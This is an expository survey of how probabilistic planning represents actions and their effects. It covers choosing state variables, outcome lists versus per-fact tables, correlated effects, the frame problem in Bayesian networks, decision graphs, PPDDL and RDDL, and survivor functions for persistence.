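A representation should therefore omit any variable that the known facts *screen off*, meaning that the variable makes no further difference to the answer once those facts are known. For example, someone who can see both locks after the turn doesn't need to know what state they were in before it.

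In the weather example, each day's air pressure depends on the previous day's, so the full network goes back infinitely far. With a penalty of 0.02 per day, the best small network never went back more than three days in the settings tested, however strongly the pressure persisted.

The other main example shows the effect of neglecting a cause. Mary is wearing cycling gloves, perhaps because she is going cycling or because she has lost her usual gloves. If each cause has a prior probability of 0.5 and always produces its effects, the full network gives a probability of 0.673 that she has her bicycle with her. Leaving out the lost gloves raises this to 0.955, with a loss of 0.594 bits. If each cause produces its effects only one time in ten, the loss rounds to zero. The arrows are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether to include the lost gloves.

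Icard and Goodman also found that the smaller network can do better than the full one. A reasoner who answers by drawing one random sample from the distribution is right 56% of the time with the full network and 66% with the small one. This advantage depends on the way of answering, because a reasoner who always picks the likelier answer is right 67% of the time with either network.

Some evidence suggests that people simplify in this way. They tend to ignore alternative causes when they predict an effect but not when they diagnose a cause, and in Icard and Goodman's calculations, ignoring them reduces accuracy much more in diagnosis than in prediction. But people also ignore alternative causes when this makes their predictions badly wrong.

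The main limitation, which Icard and Goodman admit, is that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view, since measuring the loss requires the full network's answer. This is practical for a modeller who builds a large network once, prunes it, and uses the small one many times, but not for a reasoner with a new question. The rule also cannot add a variable that the full network lacks.

### Adding variables as they come up

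Later work has looked for ways to choose variables during reasoning. In *The Causal Frame Problem*, Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) assign each variable a "potential level" that encodes its position relative to its neighbours in the network. They use these levels to explain how a reasoner might consult only part of the network. Ho and colleagues (2022) proposed another approach, *value-guided construal*. As *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes it, people plan with a subset of the objects around them, such as the two cars on the road, chosen to be small but still give a good plan.

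Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out a paradox in such proposals. Scoring a subset exactly requires simulating every object, so finding the best subset takes more work than simulating them all. Their model starts a simulation with almost nothing in it. At each step it looks a short way ahead, adds any object the simulation is about to run into, and sometimes forgets objects it has not needed for a while.

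They tested it on Ho and colleagues' data, including two experiments in which people planned a route through a maze and had to move the mouse over the walls to see them. The model's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. In a test of people's memory for the walls, the two models did almost equally well. The new model also used fewer objects on average. But it assumes that objects affect each other only at close range and that the planner can inspect the scene at any time, so it would fail on a suitcase that opens by remote control.

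When a question is posed in words, there is no scene to inspect for the relevant facts. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tests a system in which a language model lists the relevant variables and their dependencies and writes them as a small probabilistic program, which then calculates the answer. The test questions were about sports matches, and in the third experiment volunteers added details of their own, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, so a list of variables drawn up beforehand would not have been enough. The programs matched people's judgements better than the language model's direct answers did, most clearly in this experiment.

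Wong and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far behind current language models, and they expect stronger models to do better both alone and when writing programs. Many of the programs also did not correctly represent that a pulled shoulder weakens an athlete in later matches, until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for such relations over time.

### Checking a list of facts

A modeller can check a draft list of facts by asking whether the next state depends only on the present state and the action, which is called the *Markov property*. A table of transition probabilities assumes this property, since it has no place for earlier states. Suppose a model of trolleys in a corridor records only their position. Of two trolleys at the five-metre mark, the one that was at four metres a second ago will roll on, and the one that was already at five will stay put. The model represents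 both by the same state until the modeller adds speed as a fact.

Records of past cases can be used to check whether the state includes enough facts. Among cases with the same present state and the same action, those with different histories should have the same distribution of outcomes. If they do not, the state is missing a fact, perhaps a hidden lasting cause such as a rusty lock. The check cannot reveal a missing fact that never varied in the records. For example, if every suitcase was in a warm room, the check would not show that temperature matters.

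Counting how many facts each action changes also helps. In the case with ten locks, opening all ten, one at a time, makes ten changes if there is a fact for each lock. It makes nineteen if the facts are the state of one lock and nine facts about whether two locks match. If many unrelated actions change a fact, the modeller can often define it from the other facts and compute it when needed.

How natural a fact looks is a poor guide to whether the model should include it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a tea-cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. If the model records the spoon's coordinates, moving the cup changes two facts, the cup's location and the spoon's, but if it records that the spoon is in the cup, moving the cup changes only one. Likewise, if a single lever turned both locks of the suitcase, "the locks match" would persist when the lever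 was turned.

Choosing facts so that few of them change can conflict with keeping the Markov property. A modeller who drops lock 2 has fewer facts to update, but whether turning lock 1 opens the suitcase then depends on whether someone turned lock 2 earlier. Dropping the suitcase's colour does no such harm, unless someone needs it to identify the suitcase.

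## Writing an action's direct effects

After choosing the facts, the modeller has to write down what each action does to them. When an action's results are uncertain, the modeller can do this in two main ways: list the possible outcomes, each a definite change with a probability, or give every fact its own probability table in a two-step network, as in the suitcase example.

### Lists of outcomes

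The planner BURIDAN uses lists. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, define an action as a set of entries with three parts each: a *trigger*, which is the condition under which the entry applies, a probability, and the changes that follow. Exactly one trigger must hold in any state, and the probabilities of the entries that share a trigger must add up to 1. In their example, a robot tries to pick up a block with a gripper that may be wet:

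| Trigger | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper dry | 0.95 | Robot holds the block |
| Gripper dry | 0.05 | None |
| Gripper wet | 0.5 | Robot holds the block |
| Gripper wet | 0.5 | None |

If the gripper is dry with probability 0.7, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. BURIDAN searches for a plan that reaches its goal with at least a required probability. If the required probability is 0.9, the robot should first try to dry the gripper, which works 80% of the time. The gripper is then dry with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.923.

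These are probabilities of changes. The 0.95 is the probability that the robot holds the block after the attempt only if it was not holding it before. If there was a 0.4 chance that the robot already had the block, the probability that it holds the block afterwards is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97, because no entry makes the robot lose it. A real robot might knock a held block loose by grasping at it again. Kushmerick and colleagues point out that their list omits this and that a modeller could include it by adding "holding the block" to the triggers.

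No set of triggers can cover everything that might matter, such as grease on the block. *A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* (2013) takes this as a reason to treat all effects as probabilistic.

### The delta rule

The list for picking up the block does not mention the block's colour, so the colour stays the same. BURIDAN applies what Pearl calls the delta rule to each outcome separately, changing what is listed and leaving the rest alone. Chance determines which outcome occurs, but each outcome changes the state deterministically, as in STRIPS.

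The delta rule assumes that each entry names everything that changes in that outcome. Leaving a fact out therefore amounts to claiming that it does not change. This is easy to get wrong when something other than the action causes the change. When the office robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* hands over coffee in the right office, it meets the request with probability 0.95 and spills the coffee otherwise. As before, new mail arrives with probability 0.2 during the step. A list with only the two coffee outcomes would imply that mail never arrives during a delivery. The correct list has four outcomes:

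| Request met | Mail arrives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.76 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.19 |
| No | No | 0.04 |
| No | Yes | 0.01 |

Each additional independent event doubles the list. A modeller can avoid this by writing one short list for the coffee and another for the mail, then multiplying the probabilities from the two lists.

The rule also assumes that the named changes have no further consequences, which is why it failed for the suitcase's spring.

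### One table per fact

A two-step network handles independent effects without any such trick. In another example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a robot spray-paints ten parts, and each part independently takes the paint with probability 0.9. The network needs ten probabilities, while a plain outcome list needs 1,024 entries, one for every combination of painted and unpainted parts.

Each added parent multiplies the number of rows in a table. The table for the coffee request has 20 rows, since the request depends on which of five places the robot is in, whether it has coffee and whether there was already a request. But these rows cover only three cases. After a delivery in the right office, the request remains with probability 0.05. Otherwise, an existing request remains, and a new one appears with probability 0.2 if there was none. A decision tree avoids most of the repetition by testing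 one parent at a time and stopping once the probability is determined.

Tables can also go wrong when effects are correlated. Suppose someone drops a tray with two intact glasses on it. Half the time it lands hard and both glasses break, and otherwise neither does. An outcome list needs two entries, "both glasses broken" and "no change", with probability 0.5 each. Separate tables give each glass a probability of 0.5 of breaking, which is correct, but the network then multiplies the two as if they were independent:

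| Result | Outcome list | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| Both glasses break | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one breaks | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither breaks | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The separate tables still give the right probabilities for each glass alone and the right expected number of broken glasses, which is one. But they give a probability of 0.75 that at least one glass stays whole, when the correct probability is 0.5. The modeller can't detect this error from records of how often each glass breaks, and needs to know how often they break together.

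### Repairing the network

One repair is a same-time arrow from glass 1 after the drop to glass 2 after the drop. It is tempting to write that glass 2 breaks exactly if glass 1 is broken afterwards. This fails if glass 1 was already broken, since its state afterwards then reveals nothing about how the tray landed. The table for glass 2 therefore also needs glass 1's earlier state as a parent. If glass 2 was intact before the drop, its table is:

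| Glass 1 before | Glass 1 after | Probability that glass 2 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Broken | 1 |
| Intact | Intact | 0 |
| Broken | Broken | 0.5 |

The outcome list needs no such care, because "both glasses broken" changes nothing about a glass that is already broken.

The arrow is also odd, since neither glass breaks the other. It is more natural to add a variable for the landing, which is hard with probability 0.5, and make it a parent of both glasses. The glasses then need no arrow between them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* does this for a robot that spills its coffee with probability 0.3 as it leaves a hallway, and in half of those cases also loses the mail it is carrying. The added variable has three values: nothing lost (0.7), only the coffee lost (0.15) and both lost (0.15). Separate tables for the coffee and the mail would give probability 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 to losing only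 the mail, which never happens.

In 1997 Michael Littman showed that a program can convert any two-step network into outcome lists, or into a network without same-time arrows, with at most a polynomial increase in size. The conversion introduces actions and variables with no physical meaning, so people are unlikely to write a model that way by hand.

A planner must also be able to use the correlations. Structured policy construction, a planning algorithm for two-step networks, originally could not handle correlated effects. *Correlated Action Effects in Decision Theoretic Regression* (2013) adds the step needed to handle them.

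### Completing whole outcomes

Correlated effects also explain why Reiter's method, which completes the model one fact at a time, does not work for uncertain actions without changes. Boutilier and Friedman, in *Nondeterministic Actions and the Frame Problem*, give the example of forcing a door that has an unreliable alarm. The door may stay shut, open silently, or open and set off the alarm. Stating separately that the door may or may not open and that the alarm may or may not sound allows a fourth outcome, in which the alarm sounds although the door stays shut.

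Their solution is to have the modeller list whole outcomes and then to complete the list. Facts that no outcome mentions, such as whether it is raining, persist as in Reiter's method. For the door and the alarm, further formulas state that one of the listed outcomes occurs, that any fact the outcome does not name keeps its value, and that each listed outcome is possible. If the door was shut and the alarm silent, and the alarm is sounding after someone tries to force the door, then the door must be open. If the alarm was already sounding, the door may still be shut, because a failed attempt would leave the alarm on. When every action has a single outcome, the method gives the same results as Reiter's.

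Boutilier and Friedman insist on a list of outcomes because a statement such as "the action causes P or Q" is ambiguous. The action might cause P alone, Q alone or both. Any one or more of these three results could be possible, so the statement fits seven different actions, three of which have only one possible result. A list of outcomes describes an action whose result is uncertain, while the "or" may only express the modeller's ignorance of what the action does. Boutilier and Friedman's lists contain no probabilities, but adding one to each outcome gives a list much like BURIDAN's.

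### Uncertainty about which action occurred

Another group of methods keeps Reiter's axioms and moves the uncertainty elsewhere. For the unreliable suitcase lock, suppose there are two actions, a turn that works and a turn that jams, and chance decides which one occurs. Each has a definite result, so a successor state axiom is possible again:

open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = turn-works ∨ open(s)

The 0.9 is now the probability that the turn was one that works.

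Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, whose work first appeared in 1995, develop this idea for a robot that moves along a line. Their action advance(x, y) has two numbers, the distance x that the robot tries to move and the distance y that it actually moves. The robot chooses x but has no control over y. The axiom for its position uses only y:

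position(do(a, s)) = position(s) + y if a = advance(x, y), and position(s) otherwise

A separate *likelihood* function gives the probability of each y for a given x. The robot cannot tell which y occurred, so it has to consider every action it cannot distinguish from the real one. For each starting situation and each such action, it multiplies the situation's probability by the action's likelihood.

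For example, suppose the robot is at the 2-metre mark with probability 0.75 and at the 3-metre mark with probability 0.25, and it tries to move one metre. It moves one metre with probability 0.8, two metres with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1. The products are:

| Start | Moves 0 m | Moves 1 m | Moves 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m (0.75) | at 2 m: 0.075 | at 3 m: 0.6 | at 4 m: 0.075 |
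| 3 m (0.25) | at 3 m: 0.025 | at 4 m: 0.2 | at 5 m: 0.025 |

Adding the entries for each position gives 0.075 for 2 metres, 0.625 for 3, 0.275 for 4 and 0.025 for 5. The most probable position had probability 0.75 before the move and 0.625 after it, so moving made the robot less sure where it is. Its colour is unchanged in all six cases, because advancing does not appear in the successor state axiom for colour.

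The likelihood can depend on the situation. Bacchus and colleagues give the robot's error a standard deviation of 0.5 on ordinary ground and 2.4 on a slippery surface, while the axiom for position stays the same. Correlated effects need no special treatment. Dropping the tray is modeled as a choice between a hard drop and a soft one, and the axioms for both glasses refer to the same drop.

### Independent choices

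Poole's 1996 paper *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (Poole, 2013) keeps a single action for each thing the robot attempts and puts chance into the conditions of the rules. His *independent choice logic* has a set of independent random choices and deterministic rules that specify their consequences. In an example where a robot fetches a key, one rule says that the robot is carrying the key after trying to pick it up if the robot and the key were in the same place and "pickup succeeds" is true. Another says that a robot carrying the key still has it after any action other than picking it up or putting it down, provided that "keeps carrying" is true.

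Poole (1998), in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans*, develops the approach further, giving "pickup succeeds" probability 0.88 and "keeps carrying" probability 0.95. If the robot is next to the key, tries to pick it up and then performs two other actions, it has the key at the end with probability 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.79. Poole discussed this version in a published exchange with Reiter.

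Independent choices can still produce correlated effects, because several rules can use the same choice. In Poole's example, a robot passing some stairs falls with probability 0.1. One rule uses this choice to determine whether the robot reaches its destination, and another whether it crashes. If each rule used a separate, independent choice, the robot would both arrive and crash with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

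In the approach of Bacchus and colleagues, a situation records what actually happened, such as a failed pickup, while in Poole's it records only what the robot tried to do. Reiter found the axioms of Bacchus and colleagues "perfectly straightforward" and Poole's "somewhat opaque". An advantage of Poole's choice is that a robot always knows which situation it is in, because it knows what it has tried, even when it does not know which facts are true there.

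Poole's rules can also be much shorter than an outcome list. If a robot waits while ten facts may each lapse independently, a plain list in the style of BURIDAN has 1,024 outcomes, but the rules need only one choice per fact. The rules are no shorter if the lapses depend on one another in arbitrary ways, because the modeller must then specify 1,023 separate probabilities in any notation.

### Results without a probability

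Poole's logic requires a probability for everything uncertain, but PC+, the language Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2012) present in *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories*, does not. PC+ assigns probabilities to the values of *context variables*. When a robot sets off for room A, a context variable takes the value "ok" with probability 0.95 and "fail" with probability 0.05. One law puts the robot in room A if the value is "ok", and another leaves it where it was if the value is "fail". Inertial laws handle persistence. But if the robot picks something up in a room with two objects, the laws allow it to end up with either one and give no probabilities. An action therefore leads to a probability distribution over sets of states.

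Suppose the robot starts in an empty room and sets off for room A, where both objects are, to pick one up. It ends up holding an object with probability 0.95. The probability that it ends up holding the first object could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

Poole (1998) rejects this kind of openness for practical decisions, arguing that an agent that has to act will act on some probabilities anyway. Eiter and Lukasiewicz reply to such views by citing Halpern and Tuttle, who hold that some choices are not probabilistic and should not be modelled as if they were. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also criticise an earlier action language for assuming equal chances whenever the probabilities are unknown. In the example, equal chances would give the first object a probability of 0.475. A modeller who needs the robot to fetch that object at least 40% of the time would then accept the plan, even though the robot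 might always take the other one.

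## Filling in the facts an action does not touch

An outcome list can leave out the facts an action does not change, but a two-step network needs a complete table for every fact. The suitcase's network therefore had rows that recorded only that lock 2 and the colour stayed the same.

In 1996 Boutilier and Goldszmidt defined the frame problem for Bayesian networks as the need to write out such rows and the arrows that go with them. The arrows represent persistence correctly, but the modeller still has to draw each one and fill in its table. Some teaching material nevertheless presents the arrows as a solution, such as the tutorial slide *Structured representation*, which lists "persistence arcs: a solution to the frame problem".

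### The eight rows for "broken"

Boutilier and Goldszmidt's example is again the drop. Whether the object is broken afterwards depends on three facts beforehand, so the table has eight rows:

| Robot holding it before | Fragile | Broken before | Probability that it is broken after | What the row records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Effect of the drop |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Effect of the drop |
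| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Stays as it was |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | Stays as it was |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Stays as it was |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | Stays as it was |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Stays as it was |
| No | No | No | 0 | Stays as it was |

Only the top two rows describe what a drop does. The other six copy the old value because the drop does not affect the object in those cases. The glue's table has two rows, and both copy the old value because no drop affects the glue.

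The frame problem for networks therefore has two parts. One is the persistence of *unaffected* facts, such as the glue, whose arrow and entire table serve only to carry the old value forward. The other is the persistence of *affected* facts, such as "broken", which the action changes under some conditions and leaves alone under the rest. A program that copies every fact the modeller has not mentioned handles the glue but not "broken", which the modeller did mention. If the program set the six missing rows for "broken" to 0, the network would imply that a broken rubber toy becomes unbroken when dropped.

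### Letting a program write the rows

The modeller specifies only the arrows and probabilities that describe an action's effects, and a program adds the rest. For the drop, the modeller states that an object is broken afterwards if the robot was holding it and it was fragile, and that the robot is holding nothing afterwards. If a fact has no table, the program draws an arrow from the fact's earlier copy and sets the probability that the fact is true to 1 if it was true before and 0 if it was false. If a fact has a partial table, the program makes the earlier value a parent and copies that value in every case the modeller did not cover. The finished network for the drop has thirteen table rows, and the program can supply ten of them.

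*A Structured, Probabilistic Representation of Action* also assumes that whatever an action does not affect persists, and compares this with STRIPS. Like Reiter's axioms, the method is correct only if the modeller has listed every effect. If the modeller forgets an effect, the model looks the same as if they had considered it and ruled it out, whereas the gap would be visible in a table filled in by hand. Boutilier and Goldszmidt mark each persistence entry in their diagrams with an asterisk, and software that does the same gives a reviewer a list of entries to check. In the suitcase network, for example, the reviewer would find an asterisk on "the case stays shut", which is wrong when the last closed lock opens.

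When an action's effects are uncertain, it is easy to miss a persistence error that the program cannot correct. Suppose a drop breaks a fragile object only 80% of the time. In the table, only the probability that an intact object breaks should change from 1 to 0.8. The probability that an already broken object stays broken should remain 1, because lowering it to 0.8 would mean that dropping a broken vase repairs it 20% of the time. If the vase was already broken with probability 0.4, the correct probability that it is broken after the drop is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, whereas changing both entries gives 0.8.

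The program does not catch this error, because the modeller has covered the case. Outcome lists avoid it because they give probabilities of changes. A modeller can do the same here by entering the probability that the drop breaks an intact object and letting the program compute the row for a broken one.

### Putting all the actions in one network

Filling in the rows saves the modeller work, but the rows still take up memory, and a planner still has to compute with them. Boutilier and Goldszmidt treat the size of the model as a separate problem from the work of specifying it.

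So far each action has had its own network. Decision analysts usually put all the actions into one influence diagram, with an action variable whose value is the action taken. Nearly every fact changes under some action, so the action variable must be a parent of nearly every fact, which multiplies the rows of each table by the number of actions. This alone would be no worse than a separate network for each action.

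The other parents cause a larger problem. Suppose the model has four actions: dropping, repairing, painting and moving. Repairing needs glue, so glue has to be a parent of "broken". An ordinary table has a row for every combination of the action and the other parents' values, so it must list drops with and without glue separately, though glue makes no difference to a drop. It must also list painting separately for every combination of glue, the robot's grip and the object's fragility, none of which matters for painting. In separate networks, "broken" needs eight rows for dropping, eight for repairing and two each for painting and moving, 20 in all. In the single network it needs 4 × 2⁴ = 64.

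### Decision trees and decision graphs

The waste arises because an arrow is either there or not, whereas many dependencies hold only in some circumstances. Fragility affects the result of a drop only if the robot is holding the object. A decision tree can express this. For a drop, it first tests whether the robot is holding the object. If not, the object stays as it was. If so, the tree tests whether the object is fragile. A fragile object ends up broken, and any other is unchanged. Each of the two cases where the object is unchanged needs one branch for broken and one for intact, so the tree has five branches instead of eight rows.

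In the network with all the actions, the tree tests the action first, so the subtree for dropping does not test glue. With four actions, the tree has 14 branches, while the table has 64 rows. But painting and moving each need their own subtree, with two branches that only copy the old value. With twenty actions, eighteen of them harmless, the tree for "broken" has 46 branches, and 36 of them only copy the old value for the harmless actions.

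A *decision graph* removes this repetition because different branches can lead to the same place. In the graph for "broken", every branch on which nothing happens leads to the same test of whether the object was broken before. The test of the action has one branch for dropping, one for repairing and one for all other actions, and this last branch goes straight to the shared test. The graph has six tests and four results, however many harmless actions the model contains. It has the same content as Reiter's axiom for "broken", and Boutilier and Goldszmidt note that the graph and the axiom are also the same size when each effect depends on a simple conjunction of conditions.

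Sharing also helps within a single action. Suppose that arming an alarm sets it ringing if any of ten doors is both unlocked and ajar. An ordinary table has more than a million rows. A door can fail to set off the alarm in two ways, by being locked or by being unlocked but not ajar. A decision tree repeats the tests for the remaining doors after each, so it needs at least 1,024 branches. In the graph, both lead to the same test of the next door, so it needs two tests per door and one for whether the alarm was already ringing.

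### Occurrence variables

Decision graphs require software that can read them, but Boutilier and Goldszmidt offer another method that uses only variables and arrows. For each action they add an *occurrence variable*, which is true if that action occurred. The action variable has an arrow to every occurrence variable, and an occurrence variable has an arrow to a fact only if its action affects that fact. "Broken" has arrows from "a drop occurred" and "a repair occurred", but not from the occurrence variables for painting or moving.

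The size of the table for "broken" then no longer depends on the number of actions. It has 48 rows, one for each combination of three cases (a drop, a repair, or neither) with the sixteen combinations of the four earlier facts. With the action variable as a parent instead, the table has 320 rows for twenty actions. There are 48 rows only if at most one occurrence variable can be true at a time, which is not the case if one person can drop an object while another is repairing it.

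### Sizes for a whole model

Suppose a model has 50 facts and 20 actions. Each action affects three facts, so there are 60 effects in total. Each affected fact depends on the earlier values of three facts, including its own, as with "broken". The size of some methods depends on how the effects are distributed among the facts, so suppose also that 40 facts are each affected by one action and the other ten by two.

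| Form of the model | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each action | 20 × (47 × 2 + 3 × 2³) | 2,360 rows |
| One network with an action variable, ordinary tables | 20 × 50 × 2⁶ | 64,000 rows |
| One network with an action variable, decision trees | 940 × 2 + 60 × 5 | 2,180 branches |
| Occurrence variables, ordinary tables | 40 × 16 + 10 × 96 + 20 × 20 | 2,000 rows |
| Occurrence variables, decision trees | 40 × 7 + 10 × 12 + 20 × 2 | 440 branches |
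| Decision graphs with an "else" branch | 60 × 3 + 50 × 4 | 380 tests and results |

Of the 2,360 rows in the separate networks, 1,880 are for facts that the action never affects. If the tables for the affected facts resemble the one for "broken", another 360 rows also describe facts that persist, which leaves 120 rows that describe effects. About 95% of the rows that a modeller writes by hand would then describe facts that stay the same.

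The formulas for the separate networks and for the single network with ordinary tables are Boutilier and Goldszmidt's. A fact's own earlier value counts as a parent, which Boutilier and Goldszmidt overlook when they remark that a fact's parents never outnumber the conditions of its effects. For example, "broken" has two conditions under a drop but three parents. If effects have three conditions besides the earlier value, the formulas need 2⁴ instead of 2³, and the separate networks then need 2,840 rows.

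The 2⁶ in the single network comes from assuming that six earlier facts matter to each fact once all the actions are combined. Boutilier and Goldszmidt say only that this number is typically much larger than the number for a single action. Six is high for a model in which most facts have one action that affects them. If 40 facts are each affected by one action and ten by two, with no conditions in common, the single network needs 12,800 rows, which is still more than five times as many as the separate networks.

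Decision trees barely improve on the separate networks in this model, because 940 of the 1,000 pairs of action and fact are pure persistence and each still takes two branches. Occurrence variables with ordinary tables do little better, and 400 of their rows serve only to define the new variables. Boutilier and Goldszmidt estimate that the method using occurrence variables is about as large as graphs with an "else" branch. In this model, that is true only if a tree replaces each table. Their formula for the size of the compact forms multiplies the number of facts by the number of actions that affect each one and the number of conditions per effect, which gives 50 × 1.2 × 2 = 120. This counts only the conditions, while the 380 also includes the results and the persistence tests.

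### Actions first: PPDDL

Few modellers build these graphs by hand. They write their model in a planning language, and the language determines what happens to a fact that the modeller doesn't mention. The Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, or PPDDL, dates from 2004, when the International Planning Competition held its first probabilistic track. A PPDDL model is a list of actions, each with its effects. The drop, with its 80% chance of breaking a fragile object, looks like this:

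```
(:action drop
  :effect (and (not (holding))
               (when (and (holding) (fragile))
                     (probabilistic 0.8 (broken)))))
```

The action's definition does not mention glue, sturdy objects or the other 20%. *PPDDL1.0*, Younes and Littman's definition of the language, specifies that any leftover probability means no change. In its formal semantics, the next state starts as a copy of the present one, and an effect overwrites only the variables it names. Both parts of the frame problem disappear, since no effect names the glue and the `when` clause does nothing if its condition is false. The 0.8 is the probability of a change, so a vase that was already broken stays broken.

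In their example, one of two packages contains a bomb. Dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb, and each dunk clogs the toilet with probability 0.05. The goal is to defuse the bomb without clogging the toilet. Someone who does not know which package contains the bomb can dunk both and succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. This calculation assumes that the bomb stays defused while the other package is dunked and that the toilet stays clear between dunks, but neither assumption is written in the model.

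### Facts first: RDDL

The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, RDDL, replaced PPDDL in the competition in 2011. Sanner and Yoon (2011), in *IPPC Results Presentation*, gave the organisers' reasons. They wanted problems such as traffic lights and lifts, with simultaneous actions, events independent of the agent, and probabilities that depend on the state in complicated ways. Sanner and Taitler (2024), in *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym*, describe the change as a move from an "action-centric" to a "fluent-centric" language. An RDDL model has one rule per fact, which gives the fact's next value. The apostrophe marks the value after the step:

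```
broken' = if (drop ^ holding ^ fragile)
            then [if (broken) then true else Bernoulli(0.8)]
          else if (repair ^ holding ^ hasglue) then false
          else broken;
hasglue' = hasglue;
```

The rule for "broken" is a decision graph with an "else" branch, written as a program. `Bernoulli(0.8)` is a random draw that is true 80% of the time. The modeller still has to write the last branch and the rule for the glue. Every state fact requires such a rule, according to the *RDDL Language Description* of pyRDDLGym, the software most people now use for the language. So the modeller writes persistence once per fact, 50 times in the model above, instead of once for each of the 940 pairs in which an action does not change a fact.

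The tutorial *Fighting Wildfires* has a larger example, a map whose cells can catch fire. An unburnt cell with fuel ignites with a probability that rises with the number of burning neighbours, from about 0.01 with none to 0.38 with four and 0.97 with eight. Cells that the firefighters must protect are an exception, because they cannot ignite unless a neighbour is burning. The rule for "burning" ends with a branch, commented "State persists", that keeps the old value. If nobody puts a fire out, this branch keeps it burning for one more step, after which the cell has no fuel left. The same rule applies to every cell, whether the map has nine cells or ten thousand.

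Persistence is an ordinary branch of a rule, so nothing prevents a modeller from getting it wrong. Ending a rule with `else false` resets the fact at every step in which no other branch applies. RDDL also lets the modeller declare a default for each fact, but this sets only the fact's initial value. Persistence is not always the final branch. In pyRDDLGym's lift example, the rule's first condition keeps a person waiting at a floor if they are already there and have no lift to board.

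### Choosing between the languages

Actions are easier to add in PPDDL, and facts are easier to add in RDDL. To add an action to a PPDDL model, the modeller writes its effects and changes nothing else. In RDDL the modeller must edit the rule of every fact the new action affects, and any rule the modeller forgets will keep the old value if it ends in the usual way. Adding a fact takes one new rule in RDDL, while in PPDDL the modeller has to check every action to see whether it changes the fact.

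RDDL also handles events that no action causes more easily. In a PPDDL model of the office robot, the arrival of mail has to be an effect of every action, but in RDDL it is part of the rule for mail. PPDDL handles correlated effects more easily. When a tray is dropped, a single PPDDL effect with probability 0.5 can break both glasses on it. RDDL needs an additional variable for whether the tray lands hard, and according to *Fighting Wildfires*, few RDDL planners support such variables.

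Younes and Littman showed that PPDDL is equivalent to two-step networks. Younes specifies in *Probabilistic Effects* that this holds after *grounding*, which means writing out every action for every object. Sanner and Taitler list independent random events, such as people arriving at every floor of a building of any size, among the things PPDDL lacks. This conflicts with the equivalence less than it seems to, because they want one short description that works for any number of objects.

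RDDL is the usual choice for benchmarks. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report that it has been the standard language of the probabilistic track since 2011. That track drew only four entries in 2023, though, compared with 65 for planning without uncertainty. *Vejde* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system, trained one agent for each of eight RDDL problems from earlier competitions. Outside competitions, *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) uses RDDL for a robot that shares tasks with a person, with one file for how the world changes and a small additional file for each task.

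PPDDL is also still in use. *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Constructing Planning Domain Models from Clinical Narratives* (2026) uses it to represent clinical procedures, with a system that learns each step's requirements and probable effects from sequences of surgical steps. PPDDL suits this work because it is organised by actions, and the records are lists of actions. But its convenient rule that facts stay the same unless an effect mentions them is a strong assumption about a patient. If no effect mentions blood pressure, it stays the same with probability 1 until the operation ends.

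## Setting how long facts and faults last

A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone the next time he takes that train, even if he can't say what removed it or when. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, use this example against the rule that a fact stays as it is until something changes it. Under that rule, a program can conclude that the newspaper is gone only by predicting a particular event, such as a cleaner picking it up. If the modeller has not included such an event, the program concludes that the newspaper will stay there forever. A network in which a program has filled in persistence for every untouched fact has the same flaw, because it assigns probability 1 to the newspaper still being there.

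### Survivor functions

Dean and Kanazawa replace the single rule with one or more probabilistic rules for each fact. Each rule contains a *survivor function*, which gives the probability that a fact, once true, is still true after a time t. The simplest is exponential:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which the fact ends. In the main example, a robot loads trucks at a factory, and drivers leave if they wait too long. The probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, so after two hours, or eight periods, it is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. The corresponding λ is about 0.0034 per minute, which gives an average wait of 4 hours 52 minutes.

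Such a rule fits easily into a network, as Dean and Kanazawa (1989) showed in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*. In a two-step network, the table for "truck at the dock" has the entry e^(−λΔ) in the row where the truck was there at the previous step. The entry depends on Δ, the length of the step. If a modeller shortens the step from 15 minutes to 5 but keeps the entry at 0.95, the probability that the truck is still there after two hours drops from 0.66 to 0.29. The correct entry for five minutes is the cube root of 0.95, about 0.983.

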